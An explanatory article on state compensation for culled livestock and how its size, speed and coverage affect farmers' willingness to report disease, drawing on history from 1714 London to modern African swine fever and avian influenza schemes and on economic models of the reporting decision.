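# Compensation for culled livestock and farmers' willingness to report disease

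## What culling compensation is and what it is for

Culling compensation is money the state pays an owner for animals killed by official order to stop a contagious disease. Officials and economists in the United States usually call it an indemnity. Most of it goes to the owners of animals with a notifiable disease, which owners and vets must by law report as soon as they suspect it. The owner often sees a sick animal days before any official does, and can report it, wait, or sell the herd while it still looks healthy. Governments pay compensation partly in the hope that owners will report.

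### Stamping out, from first signs to restocking

Compensation is one part of stamping out, the policy of ending an outbreak by killing infected and exposed animals, disposing of the carcasses, disinfecting and restricting movement. The process begins when someone on a farm notices a lame cow, pigs that aren't eating or several dead hens, and calls a vet or the veterinary authority. An official vet examines the animals, bans movement on and off the farm and sends samples to a laboratory. If the test is positive, or sometimes on the basis of symptoms alone, the authority orders a cull. Officials count and value the animals. Teams then kill the infected herd and any animals exposed to it, which can include healthy herds on neighbouring farms, and bury, burn or render the carcasses.

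Cleaning and disinfection follow the cull. Officials also set up a zone around the farm in which nobody may move livestock without permission, and they trace animals that left the farm before the disease was reported. The owner receives compensation after the cull, within days in good schemes. The farm stands empty for weeks or months until the authority allows restocking, often with a few test animals first.

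Days matter because animals can spread a disease before they show signs of it. Cattle plague, or rinderpest, a viral disease that killed as many as nine in ten of the English cattle that caught it, normally takes six to nine days to incubate, and an animal can pass it on for two or three days before it looks ill. The historian John Broad's *Cattle Plague in Eighteenth-Century England* gives these figures and describes something close to a natural experiment in delay. When the disease reached London's dairies in 1714, the government acted quickly and ended the outbreak in about six months, at a cost of £6,774 in compensation. When it returned in 1745, a rebellion distracted ministers for six months. They then revived the 1714 rules almost word for word, but the disease was already established in London. Eradicating it took 13 years and cost £220,000 in compensation.

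Luck played some part, since even the 1714 outbreak began to spread when the magistrates' powers lapsed for five weeks. But the rules were nearly the same both times, so the half-year delay is the most likely explanation for most of the difference. Two later outbreaks that officials responded to promptly cost £796 and £1,684.

### Three diseases

African swine fever is a viral disease of domestic pigs and wild boar that is harmless to people. It spreads through contact between pigs, scraps of infected pork, contaminated lorries and boots, and, in some regions, ticks. Acute cases cause high fever and death within days, but the first deaths in a herd can be mistaken for another pig disease. Authorities cull pigs because there is no treatment and vaccines have had only limited use.

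Foot-and-mouth disease infects cloven-hoofed animals, chiefly cattle, pigs, sheep and goats. It spreads by contact, on vehicles and clothing, and sometimes on the wind. It causes blisters on the mouth and feet that are obvious in cattle and pigs but easy to miss in sheep. Few adult animals die of it, and countries cull mainly because the disease reduces milk production and growth and closes export markets.

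Highly pathogenic avian influenza, the severe form of bird flu, hits chickens and turkeys hardest and spreads through wild waterfowl, droppings, traded birds and dirty equipment. Chickens that show symptoms are dead within 72 hours, according to the World Bank's *Enhancing Control of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza in Developing Countries through Compensation* (2006), though ducks can carry the virus with few signs. Authorities cull to protect the poultry trade and also human life. By October 2007 the H5N1 strain had infected 331 people and killed 203 of them, and affected countries had destroyed around 250 million birds, on the count in the FAO's *Compensation Programs for the Sanitary Emergence of HPAI-H5N1* (2008). (The FAO is the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization.)

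Governments usually reserve culling with compensation for diseases that are highly contagious, threaten commercially important animals, and are new to the country or rare in it. Once a disease becomes established, the case for killing every exposed animal weakens. The World Bank team observed that vaccination typically starts to replace culling when infected birds and their close contacts exceed 5 percent of the national flock.

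### Which losses the state pays for

An outbreak costs far more than the value of the animals killed. Direct loss is that value plus the cost of disposal and disinfection. Consequential loss is the further cost to the farm from empty buildings, extra feed for animals held by a movement ban, restocking, and lower prices afterwards. Indirect loss falls on businesses outside the farm, such as feed merchants, hotels and rural shops.

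Governments that compensate farmers pay for the animals they cull and usually for eggs and breeding material. Richer countries sometimes also pay for disposal and disinfection, or do that work themselves. Most schemes pay nothing for animals that die before the culling team arrives. Farmers generally bear consequential losses themselves unless private insurance covers them, although a few European governments pay part. No public compensation scheme covers indirect losses, which can be large. In the avian influenza outbreak of 1999–2000, Italy paid US$122 million for destroyed birds, while one estimate cited by the World Bank team put the indirect costs above US$400 million.

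"Full compensation" usually means only the full value of the animals, so a farmer who receives it can still lose a lot of money that year.

### Poultry farms, from industrial to backyard

The kind of farm affects how easily a government can pay the owner and how easily the owner can avoid the government. The FAO divides poultry farming in developing countries into four sectors, which differ mainly in biosecurity, the measures a farm takes to keep disease out and stop it spreading.

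| Sector | Kind of farm | Biosecurity | Birds | Usual markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Industrial and integrated (one company controls several stages of production) | High | Commercial breeds, indoors | Export and cities |
| 2 | Large commercial, not integrated | Moderate to high | Commercial breeds, indoors | Cities and countryside |
| 3 | Smaller commercial | Mostly low | Commercial breeds, sometimes outdoors | Live-bird markets |
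| 4 | Village or backyard | Low | Native breeds, outdoors most of the day | The household, neighbours, local markets |

Farms in sectors 1 and 2 keep records of birds, costs and sales, which officials can check against feed suppliers' books. Sector 3 farms often lack consistent records and backyard keepers have few or none, so somebody must count the birds at the cull. Owners can also easily sell, move or eat a small flock before a team arrives, and the birds are then very hard to trace.

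The mix of poultry producers varies a great deal between countries. When the World Bank team wrote, sectors 1 and 2 held 70 to 80 percent of the birds in Brazil and Thailand, while about a third of all birds in Indonesia and Vietnam were in backyards. A compensation scheme based on company accounts would work tolerably in Brazil and Thailand but miss a large share of the birds in Indonesia and Vietnam.

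### Two purposes, two sums

Governments pay for culled animals both to secure early disease reports and cooperation with the cull, and to compensate owners for private property the state has destroyed for the public's benefit. The World Bank team put reporting first and called the second aim compatible with it. In practice, governments have often put the second aim first. The FAO reviewed 19 Latin American and Caribbean countries and found that those which had used compensation did so to restore what the state had destroyed, with no thought of encouraging reports. In the United States, the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. A presentation on cull indemnity from Michigan State University gives the standard as fair market value, the price an informed buyer and seller would agree on in an open market.

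Both purposes require money, but the amounts can differ widely, as they did in the London outbreak of 1714. The royal surgeon Thomas Bates recorded in *A Brief Account of the Contagious Disease* that a keeper received forty shillings (£2) for a cow burnt within 24 hours of falling sick, but only the value of the skin and horns for one that had been ill longer or had died. Bates estimated that a cow cost £6 to buy and that the keeper's real loss, including idle pasture, wages and contracts for grain, was about £10.

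The Crown would therefore have had to pay at least £6 to restore the cow's full value before the disease. To get the cow reported, it only had to offer more than the keeper could expect from staying silent. Almost no animal in an infected herd escaped the disease, so a keeper who waited would probably be left with only a hide. £2 was a good offer compared with that, but a weaker one for a keeper who could drive the cow to a distant market and sell it to a buyer who didn't know about the disease. Some keepers planned to do this, and the magistrates had butchers count the herds every morning and follow any animals that left.

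An honest report also put the income from the whole herd at risk, because nobody would buy milk from a keeper known to have even one sick cow. The magistrates responded by promising a share in a public charitable collection only to those who followed the rules. Bates thought this had "a pretty good effect". The Crown's money and the collection together covered about two-fifths of the keepers' sworn losses, which was poor restitution.

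Strict restitution, which pays only what an animal is worth at slaughter, can also weaken the incentive to report. A cow dying of plague is worth almost nothing, so its owner would have less reason to report than even under the 1714 terms. The UK Parliament's *Diseases of Animals Act 1894* addressed this with two rates. For cattle with plague, the state paid half the animal's value just before it fell ill, up to £20. For other animals slaughtered under the same section, it paid the full value just before slaughter, up to £40.

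### From the cattle plague to the Bureau of Animal Industry

The London payments show that the practice is a century and a half older than Britain's cattle plague law of 1866, to which the World Bank team traced the first documented schemes. By the 1740s the government was stating its motive openly. In an Order in Council printed in The Gazette, it promised half an animal's value, up to forty shillings, "for the Encouragement of the Owners" who had their infected cattle killed and buried at once. Broad says the payments were meant from the start both to relieve losses and to speed up reports.

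Britain had let the practice lapse by June 1865, when cattle plague came back. The early orders relied on farmers to report the disease, and an inspector could then slaughter the sick animals without paying for them. Many owners hid the disease or disposed of the herd before reporting, according to Sherwin Hall's *The Cattle Plague of 1865*. In November the government dropped slaughter and relied on local movement controls, and new cases almost doubled every four weeks.

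The Cattle Diseases Prevention Act of February 1866 made slaughter of diseased animals compulsory and compensated owners out of local taxes. New cases fell from 17,875 in the week ending 23 February to 4,963 in a week of late April and 679 in a week of late June. The same law also severely restricted cattle movements and imports, so the figures do not show how much of the fall was due to compensation. The concealment of 1865 is better evidence about payment, since owners had an obvious reason to fear an inspector who could destroy their stock without compensation.

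A year later the government agreed to pay for diseased animals that inspectors had slaughtered between August and November 1865, before the Act existed. According to Hansard for 15 February 1867, a minister told the House of Commons that the rate was the same as in the Act, half the animal's value, less anything the owner had received from insurance, local rates or the sale of the carcass. The cull had ended 15 months earlier, so the payments could not prompt any reports of that outbreak and served only as restitution.

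The World Bank team dates American practice to 1884. Olmstead and Rhode (2017) recount in *The Origins of Economic Regulation in the United States* that Congress created the Bureau of Animal Industry in May of that year, and that by 1887 federal agents were imposing quarantines, entering property without warrants and destroying cattle by the thousands. In *Tuberculous Cattle Trust*, they count 3.8 million cattle destroyed in the campaign against bovine tuberculosis that began in 1917, with only partial compensation to their owners.

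### The 2006 report and its three claims

Much modern advice on compensation goes back to the World Bank document of 2006. In June of that year, as H5N1 was spreading, officials meeting in Vienna had asked for guidance on paying for culled birds in developing countries. Christopher Delgado of the World Bank led a team from the Bank, the FAO and the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI). They visited Egypt, Indonesia and Vietnam, interviewed staff and officials, and drew on an electronic consultation of 200 experts. They could use published literature for rich countries, but for poor ones they relied on project documents and mission reports that had not been formally published.

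This was a sensible way to produce advice within months, and it makes the document a good guide to how schemes ran in practice. It is weaker on cause and effect because the team ran no experiment and did not systematically compare farmers on different terms. The team also admitted that judgements of good practice are often subjective. The Bank had a stake in the subject too, because it was lending for avian influenza control and required several countries to have a satisfactory compensation scheme before it released money.

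The team's advice rests mostly on three claims. The first is that low payment leads owners to hide disease or sell their animals, so the team preferred paying 75 to 90 percent of the market price. The second is that slow payment has the same effect, so the team called for paying small farmers in cash within 24 hours of the cull. The third is that owners left out of a scheme will also hide disease and sell their animals, so backyard keepers need to be paid too.

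The World Bank team acknowledged that it had found little empirical work linking high payment to high reporting, and even less linking it to disease control. Its evidence was a set of case studies suggesting that underpayment is associated with the spread of disease. But a government short of money is likely to pay too little, pay late and miss the smallest farms all at once, so when disease then spreads, it is hard to tell from such case studies which failure was to blame.

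## When reporting pays the farmer better than hiding

A model of one farmer's choice can separate the effects of low payment from those of late payment, because each reduces the farmer's expected gain from reporting by a separate amount. Gramig, Horan and Wolf (2008; journal publication 2009) built such a model in *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection*. It assumes that the farmer knows whether the herd is infected and the government does not.

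### The Gramig model

A farmer with an infected herd can report the infection or stay silent. If the farmer reports it, officials test the herd, cull the infected animals and pay compensation, τ. The farmer loses the value of the animals, λ, and has a consequential loss, χ.

If the farmer stays silent, government surveillance finds the infection with probability q. Officials then cull the animals and pay the compensation less a fine, τ − f, which can leave the farmer owing money. With probability 1 − q nobody finds out, and the farmer disposes of the infected animals privately for their salvage value, σ. With normal profit written as π, the farmer ends up with one of these sums:

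- after a report: π − λ − χ + τ
- after silence and discovery: π − λ − χ + τ − f
- after silence without discovery: π − λ − χ + σ

Gramig and colleagues assume that a private cull costs the farmer as much in animals and lost business as an official one, so λ and χ drop out of the comparison. For a farmer who looks only at the average result of a single outbreak, reporting is at least as good as silence when

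τ ≥ σ − f·q/(1 − q)

Without a fine for hiding disease, compensation has to match what the farmer could get by selling the animals without reporting it. A fine reduces the compensation needed, but only slightly if surveillance is weak. If officials find one in ten hidden infections, the fine has to rise by $9 to offset a $1 cut in compensation.

Reporting is more attractive to the farmer in the full model than this inequality implies. The farmer in the model dislikes risk, and reporting brings a known payment while the outcome of hiding the disease is uncertain. The farmer also considers future infection, which makes reporting more attractive because an official cull always clears the disease from the farm and a private one may fail.

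The government has to set the fine without knowing how badly a given herd is infected or how careful its owner has been, and both affect how tempted the owner is to hide the disease. Suppose that compensation is 60,000 and that officials find one hidden infection in ten. An owner whose animals are visibly ill could sell them for only 30,000, so he would report even without a fine. An owner whose herd still looks healthy could sell it for 80,000, and it would take a fine of 180,000 to make reporting equally attractive. Gramig and colleagues therefore set a single fine high enough for the farmer with the least reason to report. A fine set for the average farmer would be too low to make owners of healthy-looking herds report, and those herds are the easiest to sell and so the most likely to spread the disease elsewhere.

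A high penalty for hiding disease costs nothing to farmers who report it. Jin and McCarl (2006), in *Animal Disease Related Pre-event Investment and Post-event Compensation*, modelled many farmers at once and concluded that if the penalty is large enough, the government never has to impose it. In their model, compensation is the same with or without disclosure, so the penalty must equal the extra loss from disclosing divided by the chance of discovery. For example, an extra loss of 20,000 and a 10 percent chance of discovery would require a penalty of 200,000.

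Few governments could collect such a sum from a farmer who has just lost a herd. Horan and Wolf, in *The Economics of Managing Infectious Wildlife Disease When Livestock are at Risk*, name the feasibility of fines as a limit of their approach. Hennessy (2016), in *Culling and Indemnities in Management of Infectious Animal Disease*, adds that proof is hard to obtain because the farmer may only have suspected disease, and other farms may have had it at almost the same time.

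Belgium and the Netherlands found a way, without prosecution, to penalise farmers who don't report disease. According to Gramig and colleagues, both countries stopped paying for dead animals and paid only part of the value of sick ones, so a farmer who delays reporting loses money with each death. London's magistrates used much the same rule in 1714.

### The reporting condition

The Gramig model has no term for compensation that comes late or never comes. A simpler version of the reporting condition, the requirement that a farmer expects to be at least as well off reporting as hiding, can include both:

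p·d·c·V − D ≥ (1 − q)·S − q·F

The left side is what the farmer expects from reporting and the right side what the farmer expects from hiding.

- p is the chance that the government actually pays.
- d is the discount for delay, so d = 0.87 means that 100 paid later is worth 87 now.
- c is the compensation rate.
- V is the herd's market value.
- D is the cost of the extra downtime that reporting brings.
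- q is the chance that officials discover a hidden infection.
- S is the salvage value.
- F is the fine.

Horan and Wolf derived a similar condition, in which compensation must cover the salvage value plus any extra loss that reporting causes. They concluded that market value alone is enough only when that extra loss is small.

The condition simplifies by assuming that a farmer caught hiding disease gets no compensation and pays F, whereas in the Gramig model the farmer gets compensation less a fine. Refusing compensation amounts to a much larger fine, so the simplified condition makes hiding look less attractive. It also ignores the downtime that follows discovery, which would make hiding slightly worse.

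An invented farm has a herd worth 160,000. The government pays 75 percent of market value, but farmers believe only four claims in five succeed. Payment takes about a year, so the discount factor d is roughly 0.87 for a farmer who borrows at 15 percent. Reporting also causes extra downtime that costs 20,000. A dealer would pay 96,000 for the herd today. Officials discover one hidden infection in ten and fine the farmer 20,000.

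Reporting is then worth 0.8 × 0.87 × 0.75 × 160,000 − 20,000, or about 63,500. Hiding is worth 0.9 × 96,000 − 0.1 × 20,000, or 84,400. The table shows what happens when the government changes its terms.

| Terms | Reporting | Hiding |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 63,500 | 84,400 |
| Payment immediate but still uncertain | 76,000 | 84,400 |
| Payment certain but still late | 84,400 | 84,400 |
| Payment certain and immediate | 100,000 | 84,400 |
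| Rate raised from 75 to about 94 percent | 84,400 | 84,400 |
| Detection raised from 10 to 28 percent | 63,500 | 63,500 |
| Fine raised from 20,000 to 228,800 | 63,500 | 63,500 |

A government that can't make its payments reliable has to raise the compensation rate to about 94 percent, nearly triple the chance of detection, or impose a fine well above the value of the herd. Raising the rate to 94 percent saves no money compared with paying every claim at 75 percent. The government spends an average of 120,000 per herd either way, because at 94 percent it promises 150,000 but pays only four claims in five. If it paid every claim at 75 percent and did so at once, the farmer would value reporting at 100,000 instead of 84,400.

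The farmer's attitude to risk doesn't affect which choice is better under the original terms or when payment is certain and immediate. Under the original terms, a farmer who reports ends up with 84,400 if the claim succeeds and loses 20,000 if it fails. A farmer who hides the disease ends up with 96,000 or loses the same 20,000, but the loss is half as likely. Hiding is therefore better for cautious and reckless farmers alike. Certain and immediate payment brings 100,000, more than the best result from hiding. If payment is certain but late, reporting and hiding have the same average result, so attitude to risk matters and a cautious farmer will report.

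Downtime costs vary so much between farms that one compensation rate can satisfy some owners and not others. Horan and Wolf estimate that a year's business interruption in Michigan costs $1,160 per dairy cow and $127 per feeder steer (a young animal kept for fattening). When bovine tuberculosis infected herds there, the state let farmers choose between culling the whole herd and testing it repeatedly, killing only the animals that reacted to the test. The owners of all 29 infected beef herds chose culling, while the owners of both infected dairy herds chose testing. Two dairy herds are only slight evidence, but these choices are consistent with the difference in downtime costs.

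### Fraser's range for British compensation

Fraser (2016), in *Compensation Payments and Animal Disease*, asked whether one payment could persuade a farmer both to report disease and to spend money on preventing it. Hennessy and Wolf (2018), in *Asymmetric Information, Externalities and Incentives in Animal Disease Prevention and Control*, had argued in an earlier online version that one payment could not do both, and had suggested that compensation must at least equal what the farmer would get by quietly selling the sick animals.

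In Fraser's model, a farmer decides whether to pay for biosecurity and whether to report an outbreak. In the base case, the herd is worth 100, and biosecurity costs 10 and raises the chance of staying free of disease from 55 to 75 percent. A farmer who hides an outbreak sells the herd quickly for 50, but has a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined an amount equal to the compensation for reporting honestly. If compensation is 46, hiding brings an average of 50 − 0.1 × 46, or 45.4. Reporting therefore pays slightly more, even though compensation is below the sale price.

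If compensation is too high, the farmer has no financial reason to prevent disease. In Fraser's model, biosecurity costs 10 and makes an outbreak 20 percentage points less likely. Ignoring risk aversion, it saves the farmer an average of 0.2 × (100 − compensation), which exceeds its cost only when compensation is below 50. The farmer in the model is risk-averse, which slightly widens the range of workable payments at both ends.

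| Fraser's assumptions | Compensation that secures both, as a percentage of market value |
|---|---|
| Base case | 45.2 to 50.5 |
| Quick sale brings 45 | 40.7 to 50.5 |
| Quick sale brings 55 | 49.6 to 50.5 |
| Chance of discovery 15 percent | 43.1 to 50.5 |
| Chance of discovery 5 percent | 47.4 to 50.5 |
| Biosecurity costs 8 | 45.2 to 60.3 |
| Biosecurity costs 12 | No rate works |

The range also disappears for this farmer where disease is common and the chance of an outbreak without biosecurity is 75 percent. A subsidy that cut the cost of biosecurity to 8 would bring the range back.

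British law in effect requires payment at full market value, far above any of these ranges. Fraser concluded that this almost certainly removes farmers' incentive to pay for biosecurity voluntarily, and that the state could save money by paying less. When applied to reporting, that conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions that the government pays every claim immediately and that the farmer loses nothing beyond the animals.

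These omissions matter a lot for the invented farm, which needed a compensation rate of about 94 percent. If a quick sale brought only half the herd's value, as in Fraser's base case, the farm would need 81 percent. Certain and immediate payment would reduce that to 56 percent, and also removing the downtime would reduce it to 44 percent, close to Fraser's lower limit. So half of market value might be enough from a government that pays promptly to farmers who can restart quickly, but far too little elsewhere.

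Downtime also gives farmers a reason to prevent outbreaks, so it raises both ends of Fraser's range. For a farmer indifferent to risk, the base-case range is 45.5 to 50 percent. On the invented farm, downtime costs an eighth of the herd's value, and including it raises the range to 56.8 to 62.5 percent.

### Farmers who only suspect disease

In the Gramig model, the farmer knows how far the infection has spread. Real farmers often see only a warning sign, and Hennessy uses Bayes' rule to show how weak the evidence from one sign may be. Suppose that 10 herds in 1,000 are infected, and that a sign appears in 90 percent of infected herds and 10 percent of healthy ones. Then 9 infected herds and 99 healthy ones will show the sign, so a herd that shows it has about an 8 percent chance of being infected.

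Even under a good scheme, a farmer may do better to wait when the chance of infection is this low. If payment is certain and immediate, the invented farmer gains 15,600 by reporting an infected herd. An 8 percent chance of that gain is worth about 1,300. Waiting pays better if a false alarm costs more than about 1,400 in vet's bills and blocked sales, and the farmer expects to be able to sell later at the same price.

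Farmers are often unsure whether their pigs have African swine fever. *A stochastic simulation model of African swine fever transmission*, a study of the Red River Delta in Vietnam, lists this doubt among the reasons farmers hide or delay reports. The early signs resemble those of classical swine fever, and most smallholders don't fully vaccinate their pigs, so they can easily blame another disease. Better diagnosis would help vets, but a farmer who recognises the disease sooner can also sell sooner. Costard, Zagmutt and colleagues (2015), in *Small-scale pig farmers’ behavior, silent release of African swine fever virus*, simulated emergency sales from small farms and found that improving farmers' diagnosis did not appear to be enough to reduce the risk of spreading the virus.

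### Pride, conscience and neighbours

The reporting condition includes only money. The Vietnamese farmers also worried about their farms' reputations, and stigma and distrust of officials can keep farmers from reporting even when it would leave them better off financially. On the best terms in the table, the invented farmer would hide the disease only if their reluctance to report were equivalent to a loss of more than 15,600. But a farmer who would hate to infect the neighbours' animals may report even at a loss.

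Neighbours may also affect the costs and benefits a farmer faces. Gramig (2008), in *Essays on the Economics of Livestock Disease Management*, modelled a region in which all working farms bear costs, such as movement restrictions, as new infections rise. One farmer's gain from reporting did not depend on whether others reported, so the region moved towards either every farmer reporting or none. This result depends a good deal on the assumptions that all farms are alike and the chance of detection is fixed.

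In a real outbreak, one report brings officials into the district to trace animals and inspect nearby herds. The chance of detection could then easily exceed 28 percent, the point at which the farmer in the hypothetical example stops gaining by hiding the disease. A farmer who expects a neighbour to report soon has a reason to report too, but also a reason to sell animals before officials arrive.

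### Buyers who remember

The condition also treats an outbreak as a single event, although a farmer may sell to the same buyers for years. *Shepherd's Dilemma* (Sheriff and Osgood, 2005) studies herders in the Greater Horn of Africa who export lambs to the Middle East for religious ceremonies. Importing countries had boycotted the region's livestock after outbreaks of Rift Valley fever, which people can catch from infected sheep. Herders can recognise the disease from an unusual number of abortions in the flock, but buyers can't. Herders were reluctant to help develop a forecasting and monitoring system that might have prevented further boycotts, partly because they feared that buyers would blacklist anyone who disclosed an outbreak.

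In their model, a buyer deals twice with each seller, and an animal that is sick the first time is still sick the second. If the buyer could credibly promise to forget what sellers disclosed, fairly simple contracts would get sellers to tell the truth. But the buyer gains by remembering, so a seller who admits to a sick animal loses the next sale as well.

Suppose a healthy animal is worth 100 a season to its owner and a sick one 60. Without testing, the owner of a sick animal could pass it off as healthy and collect 100 in each of two seasons. An owner who admitted the animal was sick would get only 60 in the second season, so the buyer would have to pay 140 in the first to match the 200 from hiding it. At that price, owners of healthy animals would claim theirs were sick. Sheriff and Osgood showed that the buyer could prevent this by testing some of the animals declared healthy and paying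 a bonus to owners who had told the truth.

The later *Disease Forecasts and Livestock Health Disclosure* (Sheriff and Osgood, 2010) concludes that cash alone does not secure disclosure when the parties deal repeatedly and health persists over time. Testing can secure it, but only through a complicated lottery of payments. Even an imprecise disease forecast lets the buyer obtain full disclosure with simple prices, although the forecast may leave sellers worse off.

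Unlike a lamb importer, a government that pays for a cull is not the farmers' customer, but the farmers still have to sell to their buyers afterwards, as London's milk sellers did in 1714. D therefore has to include sales lost in later years. Hennessy likewise concluded that compensation limited to current losses will not be enough to get farmers to report disease, and that the sum required might be so high that owners report healthy herds as diseased.

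### Finding a buyer for infected animals

Hiding disease pays only if farmers can find buyers for their animals, as they can in many places. According to *How could an African swine fever outbreak evolve in an enzootic context?*, farmers sold one third of the pigs on affected farms during a 2015 outbreak in Madagascar. Most of these pigs passed through middlemen. The government paid no compensation, so a farmer who did not sell faced a total loss.

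*Evidence for the presence of African swine fever virus*, a study of western Kenya, cites research in northern Uganda in which up to 20 percent of farmers reported "panic sales" of sick and healthy pigs together, often at night. In a small survey in Busia, on the Kenyan side of the border, three of 16 pork butchers said they had bought a pig after an outbreak or after farmers approached them.

*African Swine Fever Perception, Risk Factors, and Socioeconomic Disparities* records that panic sales brought lower prices in the Serengeti district of Tanzania. On the invented farm, reporting would pay better than hiding, even with the original late and unreliable compensation, if the dealer's offer fell from 96,000 to below 72,800 (about 46 percent of the herd's value). But the offer is likely to be highest in the first days, while the animals look healthy and few buyers have heard of the disease,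 which is also when a report would do most to stop it spreading.

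## Payment below market value

Payment is below market value when the owner receives less than a healthy animal of the same kind, age and weight would have sold for at the farm gate before the outbreak. A payment of $1.13 for a broiler (a chicken kept for meat) worth $1.50 is a compensation rate of about 75 percent. Governments often use a different baseline, such as the price on the day of the cull or the value of an animal that is already sick, so the same payment can look generous or poor depending on the baseline.

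### Which price, and for which animal

Livestock prices usually fall when an outbreak begins, because consumers are afraid to buy and owners hurry to sell, and then recover as animals become scarce. In Cambodia, according to the World Bank team, broilers sold for $1.04 before an avian influenza outbreak, $0.39 during it and $1.30 afterwards. A payment of $0.78 would be 75 percent of the first price, 200 percent of the second and 60 percent of the third. The price during the outbreak matters most for reporting, because it is closest to what the farmer could get by selling the birds instead. The price afterwards matters to a farmer who wants to restock. The team recommended using an average of prices before the outbreak, recalculated every four to six months to account for the effects of festivals and seasons.

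Vietnam changed how it set compensation for culled pigs twice in 2019 as African swine fever spread. According to *An Assessment of the Economic Impacts of the 2019 African Swine Fever*, the government first paid a flat 38,000 dong ($1.64) per kilogram of live pig. In March it switched to 80 percent of the local market price at the time of the outbreak. In late June, when public budgets could not cover that, it set a fixed rate of 25,000 dong ($1.09) per kilogram. Farmers in the north had been selling pigs for $1.98 to $2.24 per kilogram in February. The northern province of Hung Yen set two successive rates under the 80 percent rule because prices kept falling.

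| Terms for fattening pigs in 2019 | Payment per kg | Share of the February price in the north |
|---|---|---|
| National flat rate, for culls before 20 March | $1.64 | 73 to 83 percent |
| Hung Yen, 20 March to 5 May | $1.39 | 62 to 70 percent |
| Hung Yen, from 6 May | $1.09 | 49 to 55 percent |
| National fixed rate, from 27 June | $1.09 | 49 to 55 percent |

A Hung Yen farmer whose pigs were culled in mid-May received 80 percent of market value by the government's measure, but about half by the measure used here. The first flat rate shows the opposite effect, since it was well below February prices but slightly above the $1.61 that farmers reported just after the first outbreak.

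Tying compensation closely to market prices also caused problems. Hanoi updated its rate every morning from the prices announced by CP, a large livestock company, and provincial finance departments wanted to know which price, date and hour each claim was based on. Officials also worried that farmers whose animals were culled in different weeks would think the differences in payment were unfair.

A breeding sow is worth more per kilogram than a fattening pig because she will produce litters. Vietnam's first compensation rate did not reflect this, but the March scheme paid 1.5 to 2 times as much for breeding stock.

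The largest disagreements are over sick animals. In January 1990 the British government was paying half the healthy value of any cow with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease). According to Hansard (1990), a minister called this fair for an animal that was terminally ill "and therefore worthless". But a cow in the early stages of BSE can pass for healthy, so half of her healthy value is a poor offer to an owner who can still sell her. For the same reason, £2 was a poor offer to some London keepers in 1714.

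### Flat rates and the best animals

A flat rate pays the same sum for every animal, so it covers the largest share of market value for the cheapest ones. Thailand avoided this in the second half of 2004 by setting a separate payment for each kind of bird, at 75 percent of its farm-gate value. The table gives the full values implied by those payments and shows what would have happened if Thailand had paid $2.00 for every bird.

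| Bird | Implied full value | $2.00 as a share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Quail | $0.51 | 395 percent |
| Broiler | $1.51 | 133 percent |
| Backyard chicken | $3.00 | 67 percent |
| Laying hen | $4.67 | 43 percent |
| Turkey | $9.67 | 21 percent |

The flat rate would have given owners of healthy quail and broilers outside the infected area a reason to bring them in for culling, and owners of laying hens and turkeys inside it a reason to sell or hide them. The same happens within a single flock, when farmers hand over day-old chicks and worn-out hens but sell or hide hens in full lay. The same objection applies to China's payment of 1,200 yuan for every pig culled for African swine fever, whatever its size.

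A very low compensation rate, even one set as a fixed percentage of value, can lead farmers to sell their best animals instead of giving them up for culling. The World Bank team described an unnamed Southeast Asian country that paid about 15 percent of market value. Farmers there gave up only young birds and those in poor condition, and sold their best and most expensive birds in the market even when they were diseased. If a dealer pays 60 percent of value for a bird that looks well and the state pays 15 percent, the owner gains an extra 45 percent of the bird's value by selling, which is $0.68 for the Thai broiler and $2.10 for the laying hen. The owner of a scrawny bird that no dealer wants gets more from the state. Officials could therefore report a respectable number of birds culled while the birds most likely to be moved stayed in trade.

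Governments can limit the problem by setting rates for each age and type of animal. During the avian influenza outbreaks of 2004, for example, Ho Chi Minh City paid five times as much for a broiler more than eight weeks old as for a chick in its first week. Governments can also weigh the whole flock and pay by the kilogram, although this needs closer supervision. Valuing every animal separately is more exact but slow, and can set values too high, as happened in Britain in 2001. Differences in rates between neighbouring places also cause problems. In 2004, Ho Chi Minh City paid about 50% more than Hanoi for the older broilers, and *An Assessment of the Economic Impacts of the 2019 African Swine Fever* cites research that blamed such differences between provinces for the movement of infected animals across their borders.

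### The scrapie programme in the United States

The best measurement of how payment affects reporting comes from a US programme to eradicate scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats in the same family as BSE. An infected animal can look healthy for months or years before its behaviour changes and it starts rubbing against fixed objects. The United States found its first case in 1947, and in 1952 the federal government began the programme, under which it paid for infected sheep. Kuchler and Hamm (2000), in *Animal disease incidence and indemnity eradication programs*, used the programme's 41-year history to estimate how strongly farmers responded to the amount paid.

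The government first paid $75 for a registered (pedigree) sheep and $25 for an unregistered one. It raised these sums to $90 and $40 for the fiscal years 1976 to 1978. From 1979 it paid two-thirds of the appraised value, up to $300 for a registered sheep. This maximum was more than triple the previous payment but still below market value. For a ewe appraised at $600, it was half the appraised value.

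The number of sheep a farmer stood to lose by reporting also changed. From 1957 to 1964 and from 1976 to 1982, officials destroyed the whole flock after a confirmed case, along with any flock the infected sheep had come from. In most other years they removed only the sheep related to the infected animal through the female line and kept the rest under surveillance for 42 months.

Kuchler and Hamm counted the confirmed cases in each fiscal year and compared them with the maximum payment divided by the market price of slaughter lambs. They used lamb prices because they had no consistent series for ewes, and a ewe's value depends on the lambs she will produce. They then estimated this equation:

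ln Qₜ = λβ₀ + λ(γ₀ + γ₁Dₜ) ln Pₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) ln Qₜ₋₁ + error

- Q is the number of confirmed cases in a year.
- P is the maximum payment relative to the lamb price, lagged a year because farmers are assumed to expect last year's prices to continue.
- D is 1 in years when the rules on culling whole flocks did not apply, and 0 otherwise.
- λ is the share of the full response that comes within a year.
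- β₀, γ₀ and γ₁ are constants that the data determine.

Because the equation uses logarithms, its results are elasticities: the percentage change in cases that goes with a 1 percent change in relative payment.

| Culling rules | Elasticity within a year | Long-run elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Infected bloodline only | 1.75 | 3.39 |
| Whole flock | 1.55 | 2.99 |

Under the milder rules, a 10 percent rise in relative payment would be associated with about 18 percent more confirmed cases in the next year and eventually 38 percent more. The estimate of λ was 0.52, so about half of the response came in the first year and about three-quarters by the end of the second. Farmers seem to have responded less when a report put the whole flock at risk, but the difference narrowly misses conventional statistical significance.

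The broad pattern is visible without the equation. From 1962 to 1977, both the payment relative to lamb prices and the number of cases fell. After the maximum payment went up to $300, cases rose for more than a decade.

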